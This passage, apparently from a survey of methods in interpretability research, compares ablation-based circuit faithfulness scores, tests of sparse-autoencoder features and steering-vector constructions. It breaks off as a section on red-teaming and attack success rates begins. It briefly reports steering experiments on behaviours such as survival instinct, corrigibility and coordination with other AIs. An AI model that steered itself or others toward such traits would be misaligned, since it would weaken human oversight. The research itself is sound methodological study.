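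Two smaller details also changed the score. It rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the averages, and it was higher for sentences that mention John first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") than for sentences that mention Mary first.

These results don't support a general correction, because the same choice can have opposite effects on different circuits. Distinguishing token positions raised the score of the Mary-and-John circuit but led to low scores on the Python documentation task, which suggests that the components of that task's circuit are also important at positions its definition leaves out. On the same task, edge ablation gave much better results with averages than with resampled activations.

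The sports task shows the reason for one such gap. The model must choose between football, basketball and baseball, so guessing gives 33%. When Miller and colleagues replaced activations throughout the model with averages, accuracy was close to 33%. When they resampled, taking each replacement from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because the inserted activations supplied a wrong answer as well as removing the right one. The circuit also scored 0% with resampling. Miller and colleagues don't consider this a refutation, since Nanda and colleagues wanted to find where the model recalls the fact and didn't claim to have the full circuit.

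### The order of averaging

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and divided afterwards. It would have been just as natural to compute a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages. Suppose there are only two prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |

The average logit difference is 2.5 for both the full model and the circuit, so the ratio of the means is 100%. The mean of the two ratios is 137.5%, even though the model, the circuit and the ablation are the same.

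A ratio of means weights each prompt by the full model's logit difference, while a mean of ratios weights all prompts equally. A prompt on which the full model barely prefers one name over the other can therefore dominate the mean of ratios. If the full model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, that prompt scores 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found that individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, and that for the Mary-and-John circuit the mean of ratios was substantially higher than the ratio of means, the kind of score that had been published.

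The ratio of means has its own weakness, because errors on different prompts can cancel out. In the example, the circuit scores 100% although it is too weak on one prompt and too strong on the other. In the real data, the middle half of the per-prompt scores spans as much as 50 percentage points. A circuit that matches the model only on average is a poor explanation of what the model does on any given sentence. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

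### When the true circuit is known

Researchers could try to determine which ablation is best by testing them all on a model whose circuit is already known. Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program directly into the weights of a tiny transformer, produces such models, so researchers know the algorithm without having to infer it from experiments.

One of these models reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" it should give 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. It has one attention head that matters, and one of the edges into that head comes straight from the input. The head uses this edge only for the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so if a researcher resamples the edge from another prompt, the model still works and the edge seems unnecessary. Setting the edge to zero removes the positions,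 and the model fails.

The "true" circuit therefore contains this edge under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, even though every weight in the model is known. The researcher has to decide whether keeping track of positions is part of the task, because examining the model can't settle it.

Conmy and colleagues used two compiled models to compare three algorithms for finding circuits. All three algorithms used resample ablation or an approximation of it, but the reference circuits were the ones required under zero ablation, and none of the algorithms recovered them completely. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and compared all three with the circuits required under resample ablation. Each algorithm then recovered the reference circuits perfectly. At least part of the algorithms' apparent weakness therefore came from a mismatch between the replacement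 values they used and those used to define the reference circuits.

### Circuits from automatic search

Real models have no reference circuit, so researchers can only check whether different settings lead to the same circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (ICML), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) ran this check on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They used the Mary-and-John task, the greater-than task, and a grammar task in which the verb must agree with a singular or plural noun.

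GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by one count, and measuring each edge's effect exactly takes separate runs of the model, so most researchers estimate the effects. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient of the metric, which indicates how strongly a small change there would affect the output. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted states. Researchers then take the sum or median of each edge's estimates across many prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges.

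Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings and compared each resulting circuit with the median circuit of the seven using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in either. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's. Four of their results for the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model are below. All four were obtained with the same version of EAP-IG. The number of shared edges can be calculated from the other figures.

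| How estimates are combined | Replacement value | Edges | Circuit error | Jaccard index | Shared edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum | mean | 28 | 0.19 | 1.000 | 28 |
| sum | another prompt | 16 | 0.20 | 0.571 | 16 |
| sum | mean for each position | 33 | 0.41 | 0.298 | 14 |
| median | another prompt | 10 | 0.20 | 0.086 | 3 |

The median circuit is the one in the top row. The circuit in the bottom row has nearly the same error but shares only three edges with it. Someone who looked only at faithfulness would have no reason to prefer either circuit, and would describe quite different mechanisms depending on which one the search returned.

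The fall to 0.086 involves two changes that the table lets us separate, one to the replacement value and one to the way of combining estimates. Changing only the replacement value, from a mean to another prompt's activation, produced a 16-edge circuit that lies entirely inside the larger top circuit. The bottom circuit shares only three edges with the top circuit, so it can share at most three with the 16-edge circuit, and their Jaccard index is at most 0.13. Most of the disagreement in this case therefore came from combining estimates with a median instead of a sum.

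On the Mary-and-John task, the lowest overlap in the same model was 0.071, or one shared edge between circuits of nine and six edges. This figure deserves less weight because both circuits had an error of about 0.7 or more, so neither described the model well. The Jaccard index also falls whenever two circuits differ in size. In the base Llama model, one setting returned 448 edges on this task, including all seven edges of the median circuit, but the index was 0.016.

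The replacement value didn't always matter. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the search found the same 20 edges whether it replaced activations with their means or with activations from another prompt. A different version of EAP-IG, which interpolates between activations instead of inputs, found five edges on that task, only one of which was among the 20.

Some of the disagreement between settings would appear even if the settings stayed the same. Méloux and colleagues resampled the same prompts with replacement to make 100 new datasets, then ran the same search on each. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the resulting circuits had an average pairwise Jaccard index of 0.33, so an overlap of 0.086 should be compared with 0.33, not 1. The average over all models and tasks was 0.561, below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as the minimum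 for calling a circuit stable.

They trace this instability to individual edges. In GPT-2 small, where exact measurements were feasible, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean. But when they varied many settings at once on the greater-than task and collected 330 circuits, only 464 edges ever appeared, and seven of these were in more than 80% of the circuits. So a small core of edges may be robust even if the complete circuit is not.

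The circuit results all come from the EAP family of methods. Méloux and colleagues expect other methods to have similar problems, because they also have to combine varying scores and then apply a cutoff, but this has not been tested.

### A conclusion that survived a second ablation

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, report a finding that did not depend on the replacement value. They studied five models of up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, ranging from addition to school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they listed the top 10% of components by estimated importance, and they defined the task's circuit as the components listed for at least half of the examples. They then ablated the circuit, leaving everything else intact, and measured the loss of accuracy. As a control, they ablated random sets of components of the same size and composition.

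The ablations tested whether a task's circuit is specific to that task. Circuits of attention heads and MLPs, found with EAP-IG, were not. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating a different task's circuit. For circuits of single neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. However, the circuits of heads and MLPs were more consistent across examples. In the median case, the task circuit covered 88.6% of the components in an individual example's circuit, compared with 3.9% of the neurons for neuron circuits.

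These experiments used zero ablation, so Li and Subramani repeated them with mean ablation. The gaps became 1.6 points for heads and MLPs and 36.1 points for neurons. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under the two ablations correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLPs and 0.86 for neurons. Zero ablation therefore didn't cause the contrast between coarse and fine units.

Changing the search method made much more difference. When the search used relevance patching, which changes how gradients pass backwards through the model, the circuits of heads and MLPs had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23 with the EAP-IG circuits for the same task. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. The relevance patching circuits also mattered less to accuracy. Ablating them lowered it more than ablating random sets did, but the difference was only 11% of the original accuracy, compared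 with 56% for EAP-IG.

Zeros and means agreed closely here, while scores in Miller and colleagues' experiments varied widely, probably in part because the tests differ in two other choices. Li and Subramani removed a small part of the model and counted right answers. Wang and colleagues' test removes most of the attention heads, which gives the replacement values much more influence on what remains, and measures a logit difference, which reflects small changes. A replacement value that is harmless in one design may therefore not be harmless in the other.

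### Testing a single feature

Attention heads and neurons often take part in several unrelated behaviours, so many researchers work with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature $f$ has a fixed direction $d_f$, and at each token $t$ it has an activation $a_f$, which is usually zero. To find out whether the model uses a feature, a researcher can subtract its contribution from the model's activation $h_t$,

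$$h_t \leftarrow h_t - a_f d_f$$

and measure the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the next token before and after.

A feature is active at many tokens, so the researcher has to choose where to subtract it, and usually chooses the token where it is most active. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, August 2026), a single-author preprint, points out that this makes the choice depend on the dictionary. Another dictionary for the same model can have almost the same feature with its highest activation at a different token. Comparing the two dictionaries then also means comparing two places in the text.

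The effect of this is hard to measure because two dictionaries normally have no common list of features. Noël avoided this problem by training six dictionaries from the same random starting values, so that each numbered feature began as the same direction in all of them. The dictionaries then differed in one training choice each, such as a lower learning rate, half as many active features or a different order of the training texts. Noël did this for two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B.

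Any two dictionaries had the same top token for only 13.9% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% in the second model. This is above the 3.5% expected by chance in Gemma-2-2B, but far below what a comparison of effects assumes. Agreement in Gemma-2-2B fell from 18.1% with 96 passages to 13.9% with 384 and 10.0% with 1,536, presumably because a longer text contains more candidates for the top token.

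Noël then split the variance in the measured effects by source. Some of it arises because certain features matter more than others, and some because effects are larger overall in one dictionary than in another. The interaction between feature and dictionary reflects cases where a feature ranks high in one dictionary and low in another, which a reader would normally take as a sign that the dictionaries disagree about the feature. When Noël measured each dictionary at its own top tokens, the interaction made up 7.6% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% in Gemma-3-1B. When Noël measured the same features at tokens common to all six dictionaries, it fell to about 0% and 2.4%, respectively.

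The choice of common tokens could have produced some of this fall. Noël picked tokens at which a feature was reasonably active in every dictionary, which favours places where the dictionaries agree. A second rule without this preference again gave about 0 for Gemma-2-2B, but 6.3% for Gemma-3-1B, so roughly half of the fall for Gemma-3-1B depended on the rule. Both rules also exclude features that are never active at the same token in all six dictionaries. The main comparison uses 93 features in one model and 53 in the other.

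Another objection is that Noël's dictionaries were trained on only 12 million tokens, while production dictionaries are trained on billions. Noël therefore also examined six dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a collection released by Google, and matched features with similar directions. In each pair of dictionaries, between 30% and 48% of the matched features had the same top token. Even for near-duplicates, the figure was at most about 60%. This supports the claim that production dictionaries select different tokens. It doesn't show that using the same tokens would remove their disagreement, because the variance calculation requires a shared starting point, which the released dictionaries lack.

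A feature's effect also varied by token within a single dictionary. In an earlier run on Gemma-2-2B, differences between tokens for the same feature accounted for 67.4% of the variance. Position in the text and strength of activation together explained only 0.5% of that variation, and Noël couldn't explain the rest. Noël suggests that when a feature's effect varies this much, it might be better to report a distribution over tokens than a single number.

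In an earlier version of the preprint, Noël concluded that causal importance is not a property of a feature, but withdrew this claim after controlling for the token.

The size of the intervention can also change a conclusion. Subtracting a very active feature disturbs the model more than subtracting a weakly active one. Noël compared the rarest features of a trained dictionary with similarly rare features of a random one. The trained features had about 0.68 times the effect of the random ones by raw KL divergence, but about 1.69 times the effect per unit of disturbance. Both differences were statistically significant.

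### What published papers state

Noël also checked whether five papers that ablate single features report these choices (Bricken and colleagues, 2023; Marks and colleagues, 2024; Templeton and colleagues, 2024; Gao and colleagues, 2024; Cho and colleagues, 2026). Noël found no statement of the token position in four of them. In the fifth, Templeton and colleagues used one hand-picked token, so Noël's summary that none of the five reports the position is slightly too strong. Noël also found no statement in any of the five that the effect was divided by the size of the intervention, but this question doesn't apply in the same way to Gao and colleagues, who measured how widely an effect spreads.

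An audit like this can show only what papers state, not what the researchers did. Noël says so repeatedly, and expects that several of the teams applied such controls without reporting them. The sample is also small, and AI agents read the papers, though Noël reports confirming each paper's method against the original. Still, an unreported control doesn't help a reader who wants to compare the numbers and has to decide whether two effects come from comparable places.

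### Different ablations for different questions

One could accept all of these results and still defend current practice, because researchers who choose different ablations are often trying to learn different things and should then expect different answers. Miller and colleagues hold a version of this view. They recommend zero ablation if a circuit for the Mary-and-John task should include whatever makes the model predict a name next, and mean ablation if it should only cover how the model picks between the two names. Neither circuit is wrong, just as the compiled letter-counting model has two correct circuits.

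The argument is convincing for choices that change the estimand. The replacement value, the direction and the set can all do this, since removing a circuit and isolating it test different claims. The argument is less convincing for choices that only change how accurately someone estimates the same quantity. An activation's average over seven prompts is meant to estimate its average over a larger population, so if a score rises as more prompts are added, the rise is at least partly due to sample size. Sampling is also at least part of the reason circuits change when the prompts are redrawn. And few people who ask how much a feature matters are asking only about the token that one particular dictionary favours.

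In some cases, the claim being tested determines which ablation to use. Miller and colleagues argue that a researcher who defines a circuit by its edges should ablate edges, and that one who defines it by token positions should take those positions into account. By this standard, the published 87% comes from a test of a somewhat different claim from the one Wang and colleagues make about their circuit. The test that best fits their claim gave a median well above 100%.

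If the ablation is part of the definition of the task, as this defence holds, nobody can speak of "the circuit" for a behaviour without naming the ablation, and two faithfulness scores are comparable only if they come from the same kind of test. Researchers also have to say what they want to know before they see the scores. Otherwise, they could defend almost any result between 0% and 100% afterwards as the answer to some legitimate question.

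This suggests that when a choice changes the estimand, researchers should state which quantity they wanted to measure and why the ablation suits it. It also suggests that they should vary the other choices and report the spread of results, as Méloux and colleagues recommend for redrawn prompts and Noël recommends for dictionary training settings.

The description of the test can be short. Wang and colleagues kept the output of each attention head in the circuit at the positions where the circuit uses it, and replaced all other head outputs with position-by-position averages over about seven prompts per template with unrelated names. They left the MLPs in place and divided the resulting average logit difference by that of the full model. Giving this description alongside the 87% lets readers see that the test didn't cut individual edges.

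## Steering vectors

Whereas ablation removes something from a model's activations, steering adds something, usually to change how the model behaves. The researcher first computes a steering vector, a list of numbers meant to represent a behaviour such as refusing requests, and then adds a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model writes:

$$h_t^{(l)} \leftarrow h_t^{(l)} + \alpha v$$

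Here $h_t^{(l)}$ is the activation at layer $l$ and token $t$, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the coefficient. A positive coefficient should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one should weaken it. The model's weights stay the same.

Researchers use different names for these symbols. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) uses "steering vector" for the whole method, "steering direction" for $v$ and "steering factor" for $\alpha$. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), uses "steering strength" for $\alpha$.

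### Four early versions

Subramani and colleagues (2022) found each steering vector by adjusting it until the model was likely to produce a chosen sentence. Most later researchers have instead compared a model's activations on two kinds of text. Four early papers each gave this second approach a different name. The table follows Braun's account of the first paper and, for the other three, Im and Li's account in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025).

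| Label | Paper | Texts compared | Steering vector | Length before the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | Turner and colleagues (2023) | a single pair | difference between the two activations | as computed |
| Inference-time intervention | Li and colleagues (2023) | many positive and negative examples | weights of a classifier that separates them | one standard deviation of the activations along the vector |
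| Representation engineering | Zou and colleagues (2023) | many pairs | first principal component of the differences | 1 |
| Contrastive activation addition | Rimsky and colleagues (2024) | hundreds of pairs | mean of the differences | as computed |

The methods also differ in where they intervene. Li and colleagues changed the outputs of selected attention heads, while Rimsky and colleagues changed the residual stream (the running total of the layers' outputs) at every token after the user's prompt.

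Later accounts of these papers don't fully agree. Im and Li associate inference-time intervention with classifier weights and representation engineering with principal components, but Braun says both papers also used mean differences. Rimsky has also published as Panickssery, so the contrastive activation addition paper appears in reference lists under both surnames.

### From contrasting texts to a vector

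Braun made a steering vector for short-sightedness from 250 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. He ran each question through Llama 2 7B Chat twice, once with the letter of the impatient answer filled in and once with the letter of the patient one. He recorded the activation at that letter in layer 13 and subtracted the patient activation from the impatient one. The steering vector was the average of these differences.

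Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built steering vectors from free-text answers. They told a model to answer ordinary questions either with or without a stylistic trait, such as rhyme, and used a second model to discard answers that didn't follow the instruction. They then averaged the activations over every token of the remaining answers of each kind and subtracted one average from the other.

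Different texts can produce different vectors for the same behaviour, but that doesn't always affect how well the vectors work. Braun compared seven kinds of training prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer letter, an explicit instruction or five worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and behaviours that responded well to one kind of vector tended to respond well to the others.

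The next choice is how to turn the recorded activations into one vector. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the positive and negative activations of pair $i$. The simplest option is the mean of the $d_i$. Another is a principal component, the direction along which the $d_i$ vary most. A third is the weight vector of a classifier trained to separate positive activations from negative ones.

Im and Li show how the mean of the differences and their principal component can differ, using a case where every pair differs by the same vector $v^*$. The mean is then $v^*$, but the principal component is undefined because the differences don't vary. This holds only if the implementation subtracts the mean first, as principal component analysis normally does. Without that step, the leading direction would be that of $v^*$. A principal component also has no natural sign, so the researcher has to decide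 which direction along it represents the behaviour.

Im and Li also prove that the mean difference is the best single vector for moving negative activations onto their positive partners, if "best" means the smallest average squared distance. The proof rests on an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}\|d - v\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|d - \mathbb{E}[d]\|^2 + \|\mathbb{E}[d] - v\|^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $v$, and the second is zero when $v$ is the mean difference. However, the theorem is about distances between activations, and the vector that minimises them doesn't necessarily cause the largest change in what the model writes.

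A few unusually long differences can also dominate a mean. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that, for a concept involving the Golden Gate, some differences were roughly ten times as long as the rest. When the researchers scaled each difference to length 1 before averaging, the steering score for this concept rose by 6.54 points. The change helped with 12 of 20 concepts in Gemma 3 27B and never lowered a score by more than a point. The researchers still recommend ordinary averaging for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.3 70B, where the differences are more even in length.

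### Layers and tokens

Im and Li tried the mean difference at many layers of a Llama chat model, and its results improved up to layer 13 and got worse after that. Braun also used layer 13, out of 32. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, steered three quarters of the way through every model, which is layer 24 in Llama 3.1 8B. Subbiah and colleagues chose between layers 16 and 20 separately for each trait.

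*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) suggests a possible way to choose the layer for steering. The researchers measured how much a written instruction changes the activations at each layer. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that another team had chosen for steering was either the last one where the instruction made a large contribution or the one after it. The instruction's effect also varied substantially between tokens, while a standard steering vector adds the same amount to every token.

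Researchers have to choose token positions twice, once for reading activations and once for adding the vector. Braun read activations at the answer letter, Aparin and Gaintseva at the last token of the prompt, and Subbiah and colleagues across the whole answer. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mainly added the vector at every token of the prompt, whereas Rimsky and colleagues added it at every token after the prompt. With a 200-token prompt and a 50-token answer, the first method adds the vector 200 times and the second adds it 50 times.

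Adding a steering vector more often doesn't necessarily make it more useful. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model's arithmetic more reliable, adding them before the first calculation step, before every step, or at several kinds of position. On 512 test problems, steering more often changed more answers but mainly increased the number that got worse.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes steering at every position as the standard approach and proposes a random alternative, in which each token receives the vector with probability $p$. At $p = 0.5$, the model receives half as many additions on average, each with the same coefficient. The researchers use $p$ to trade the strength of the behaviour against fluency.

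A comparison of token positions needs to hold constant the number of times the vector is added. Otherwise, the total amount of steering varies too. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) compares methods that use the same vector, layer, strength per token and intervention budget, and differ only in which tokens they steer.

### Length and coefficient

The same steering coefficient can produce interventions of very different sizes because papers scale the steering vector differently. Suppose a model's activations have length 100 and the steering vector has length 12. With a coefficient of 4, a team that uses the raw vector adds a vector of length 4 × 12 = 48, almost half the length of the activation. A team that first scales the vector to length 1 adds a vector of length 4. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) multiplies the coefficient by the average length of the activations recorded on the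 negative examples. If that average is also 100, a coefficient of 4 adds a vector of length 400.

| What the coefficient multiplies | Length added by coefficient 4 | Coefficient needed to add 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw vector of length 12 | 48 | 4 |
| Vector scaled to length 1 | 4 | 48 |
| Vector scaled to the average activation length of 100 | 400 | 0.48 |

Coefficients can be hard to compare even when everyone uses the same convention. When Subbiah and colleagues combined several vectors of length 1, they set the coefficient to twice the average length of the raw vectors at that layer. The resulting coefficients were 30 at layer 16 and 58 at layer 20 of Qwen2.5 7B, but 4 and 8 at the same layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 16, the raw vectors therefore had an average length of about 15 in Qwen and 2 in Llama, so a coefficient of 4 on a unit-length vector adds about a quarter of the average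 raw length in Qwen but twice that length in Llama.

The same addition also affects long and short activations differently. Aparin and Gaintseva separate its effect into a change of angle and a change of length. If the steering vector is at right angles to the activation, adding a vector of length 48 to an activation of length 100 turns the activation by about 26 degrees and lengthens it to 111. The same vector would turn an activation of length 50 by about 44 degrees. A vector of length 4 turns the activation of length 100 by about 2 degrees and hardly changes its length.

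The study examined both effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Simple classifiers recognised the concepts about equally well from raw activations and from activations scaled to length 1. When the classifiers received only the lengths, they did little better than chance. The angle therefore seems to carry most of the information about these concepts.

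The length of activations still affects fluency. Aparin and Gaintseva turned every activation strongly towards the steering vector, then either restored its original length or made it 20% longer than the original. Using the longer activations reduced perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the steering tasks changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. But when they added the same vector to every activation, restoring the original lengths afterwards made little difference. All of these experiments used one way of computing the vector and one layer per model.

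The name "CAA" is an example of a jingle, a single name used for different methods. Most papers use it for contrastive activation addition, but Aparin and Gaintseva, who use CAA as a baseline, expand it as "Concept Activation Addition". They scale the mean difference to length 1 and search for the coefficient that produces a chosen average angle. Im and Li keep the vector's raw length and use a set of validation questions to choose a coefficient between 0.5 and 3. Braun also keeps the raw length but normally uses a coefficient of 1. Differences between the CAA results in these three papers may therefore partly reflect how each paper set the steering strength.

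### How to score success

Many steering experiments use questions with two possible answers. Im and Li measure the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour, and Braun measures the change in the logit difference between the two answers. These tests take little compute and are easy to repeat, but they score only a single token, so they can't show whether the steered model still writes sensible paragraphs.

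For free text, researchers usually use another model to rate how strongly the output shows the behaviour. These ratings can be wrong, and a high rating is of little use if the text is incoherent. Subbiah and colleagues therefore also ask for a coherence rating out of 100 and tune their coefficients to keep average coherence at 75 or above. Earlier researchers generally used a threshold of 50.

The threshold can decide which method comes out best. Subbiah and colleagues tried several ways of applying two vectors to Llama 3.1 8B at once, including these three:

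| How they combined the vectors | Average trait score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap between the raw vectors, then add them | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Average the raw vectors, each with its own tuned coefficient | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average the unit-length vectors and apply them at layer 20 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

The first method has the highest trait score with no threshold or a threshold of 50, but only the unit-length vectors pass a threshold of 75. The trait scores have standard errors of roughly 4 to 5 points, so their order is uncertain, but the differences in coherence are much larger.

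The two methods also add the vectors at different strengths, so these results don't show that scaling vectors to length 1 makes the text more coherent. With two traits, the unit-length method adds each vector at about the average length of a raw vector. The tuned average multiplies each raw vector by half its own coefficient, which Subbiah and colleagues searched for between about 1 and 5. The strengths are therefore similar only if the tuned coefficient is near 2. With a higher coefficient, the raw vectors disturb the model more.

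Two papers can even use "steerability" for different quantities. Braun, following Tan and colleagues (2024), plots the average logit difference against the coefficient and takes the slope. Gao and colleagues plot the share of outputs that express the concept, take the slope and divide it by the length of the vector. Doubling the vector's length therefore doubles Braun's score, if the response is linear, but leaves Gao and colleagues' score unchanged.

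The choice of baseline also affects these scores, most of which compare a steered model with an unsteered one. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* adds a comparison with a written instruction in the prompt, which is a harder test because an instruction is a simple and flexible alternative to steering.

### Comparing the constructions

Im and Li tested which construction works best when the other choices are the same. They used seven datasets about AI behaviours, including corrigibility (accepting correction), survival instinct and one-boxing (a choice in Newcomb's problem, a decision puzzle). They applied every vector to the residual stream at layer 13 and used validation questions to choose each vector's coefficient from 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3.

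The multiple-choice columns below give the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour. GPT-4 rated the free-text answers from 1 to 10, and the free-text columns give the difference between ratings with coefficients of +1 and −1. Higher is better in every column.

| Behaviour | Multiple choice: mean difference | Principal component | Classifier | Free text: mean difference | Principal component | Classifier |
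|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 68.9% | 46.7% | 41.7% | 0.22 | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| Corrigibility | 85.7% | 64.3% | 79.5% | 2.28 | −0.16 | 7.58 |
| One-boxing | 65.1% | 50.8% | 54.0% | 2.66 | −0.46 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 87.5% | 64.5% | 79.2% | 0.40 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Self-awareness | 64.9% | 36.2% | 40.3% | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7% | 54.5% | 43.1% | 0.89 | 0.14 | 1.46 |
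| Wealth seeking | 63.8% | 53.7% | 55.8% | 0.44 | 0.12 | 2.52 |

The mean difference performed best on all seven multiple-choice tests, and did so again when Im and Li used negative coefficients to suppress the behaviours. In free text, it performed best on four tests and ranked second to the classifier on the other three.

Im and Li give different reasons why the principal component and the classifier did worse than the mean difference. When they plotted the corrigibility activations, the positive and negative examples differed along a direction almost at right angles to the principal component, which had captured some other variation in the texts. The classifier's weights pointed in much the same direction as the mean difference, but their vector was much shorter and so moved the activations less.

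The vectors differ in length, so the comparison is less equal than it looks. The principal component has length 1, so even the largest coefficient adds only 3. If the mean difference had a length of 12, as in the earlier example, the same coefficients would add between 6 and 36. A principal component pointing in exactly the right direction could therefore still have scored worse. The corrigibility plot is good evidence that its direction was also wrong in that case, but the scores alone can't distinguish the effect of direction from that of length. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) avoids this problem by scaling vectors built from principal directions to the length of the mean difference before comparing them.

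The choice of layer may also have favoured the mean difference, since Im and Li used that method when they tested layers and locations. Another way of computing the vector might work best at a different layer or location. Li and colleagues, for example, originally intervened on attention heads, so the classifier results in the table apply only to their way of computing a vector, not to their complete method.

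The free-text results suggest that vector length does not fully explain the classifier's performance. On corrigibility, its vector changed the ratings by 7.58 points with coefficients of only ±1, compared with 2.28 for the mean difference. Im and Li computed new vectors for the free-text test from complete written answers, so the relative lengths may have changed. The ranking on this behaviour reversed when they changed the training texts, how they chose the coefficient and the scoring at the same time.

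The ranking also depended on which questions Im and Li counted. On questions where the unsteered model already favoured the right answer, the mean difference lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage points, depending on the behaviour, while the classifier raised it by 1 to 12 points. The mean difference did better overall because of large gains on the other questions. Im and Li point out that it moves negative activations towards positive ones but is not constructed to preserve activations that are already positive.

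### Variation that remains with a fixed implementation

Better reporting would explain why two teams get different results from "steering vectors", but it wouldn't make the results uniform. In Im and Li's multiple-choice tests, the gap between the best and worst of the three constructions ranges from 10 to 29 percentage points, depending on the behaviour. With the mean difference alone, scores vary by 26 points across behaviours. Some of that spread comes from the model's preferences before steering, since the table gives final probabilities, not gains.

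Braun's measure removes those earlier preferences by subtracting the unsteered logit difference on each question. He applied one implementation of contrastive activation addition to 36 datasets, each with 250 training and 500 test questions. He also counted how often steering moved the model away from the intended answer. Tan and colleagues had already found in 2024 that this happened on a significant portion of inputs, and they traced some of these cases to the model's preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". Behaviours that were hard to steer in Llama 2 7B Chat also tended to be hard in Qwen 14B Chat, so the difficulty seems to depend at least partly on the behaviour or its dataset.

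Braun found that steering worked more consistently for behaviours where the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and where the positive and negative activations were well separated along the steering vector. He interprets this to mean that some behaviours don't correspond to a single straight direction, in which case no coefficient would make one vector work for every question. The evidence is a correlation across datasets for one model, so it supports this interpretation but doesn't rule out others.

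Subbiah and colleagues found that steering vectors produced some traits much better than others, even after tuning the layer and coefficient for each trait. Bullet points, a formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the easiest traits to produce in both Qwen and Llama. Rhyme, screenplay format and the third person were among the hardest. The researchers suggest that vectors work best for traits that affect a whole text, whereas rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines. Results for other traits depended on the model. Steering for emojis, for example, worked well in Qwen but not in Llama.

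Many vectors also lost strength when Subbiah and colleagues used them to steer summaries and emails instead of answers to short questions. It is unclear how much of this loss came from the new tasks, because the scoring also changed. One judge rated the answers from 0 to 100, and another rated the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. Some traits grew stronger instead, including tweet style, which became much stronger in both models.

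Steering effects also vary between prompts for the same concept. Gao and colleagues studied this with 100 concepts, including some from code and mathematics. For each prompt, they computed an ideal direction by comparing the model's activation on the original prompt with its activation on a version that asked for the concept. They then steered with a vector averaged over many examples and recorded the coefficient at which the concept first appeared. Prompts with similar ideal directions did not respond at similar coefficients. In the reported Gemma 2B results, the correlation was −0.034, not statistically different from zero.

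In Gao and colleagues' geometric argument, a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions must overlap. Several mixtures of concepts can then add up to the same difference between two activations, and the same steering vector may strengthen the target concept in one mixture but its competitors in another. They prove that, under these assumptions, nobody can reliably predict the outcome for a single prompt from the prompt's ideal direction and the steering vector alone.

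Another of their results also fits this account. When they removed the part of the steering vector at right angles to a prompt's ideal direction, the concept appeared only at higher coefficients, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence, because noise in measuring when a concept first appears would also produce it.

Gao and colleagues' results are compatible with Braun's because Braun predicts how reliably a steering vector will work across a dataset, while Gao and colleagues try to predict its effect on a particular prompt. A vector can therefore have a predictable average effect on a behaviour and still fail unpredictably on individual prompts.

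## Red-teaming and attack success rates

Red-teamers send an AI system inputs designed to make it misbehave and record what it does. They mostly work from outside the model, unlike researchers who patch, ablate or steer its activations. Developers use the results to find faults before release, and increasingly to claim that one system is safer than another. These claims usually rest on an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides that the attack succeeded.

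### What people call red-teaming

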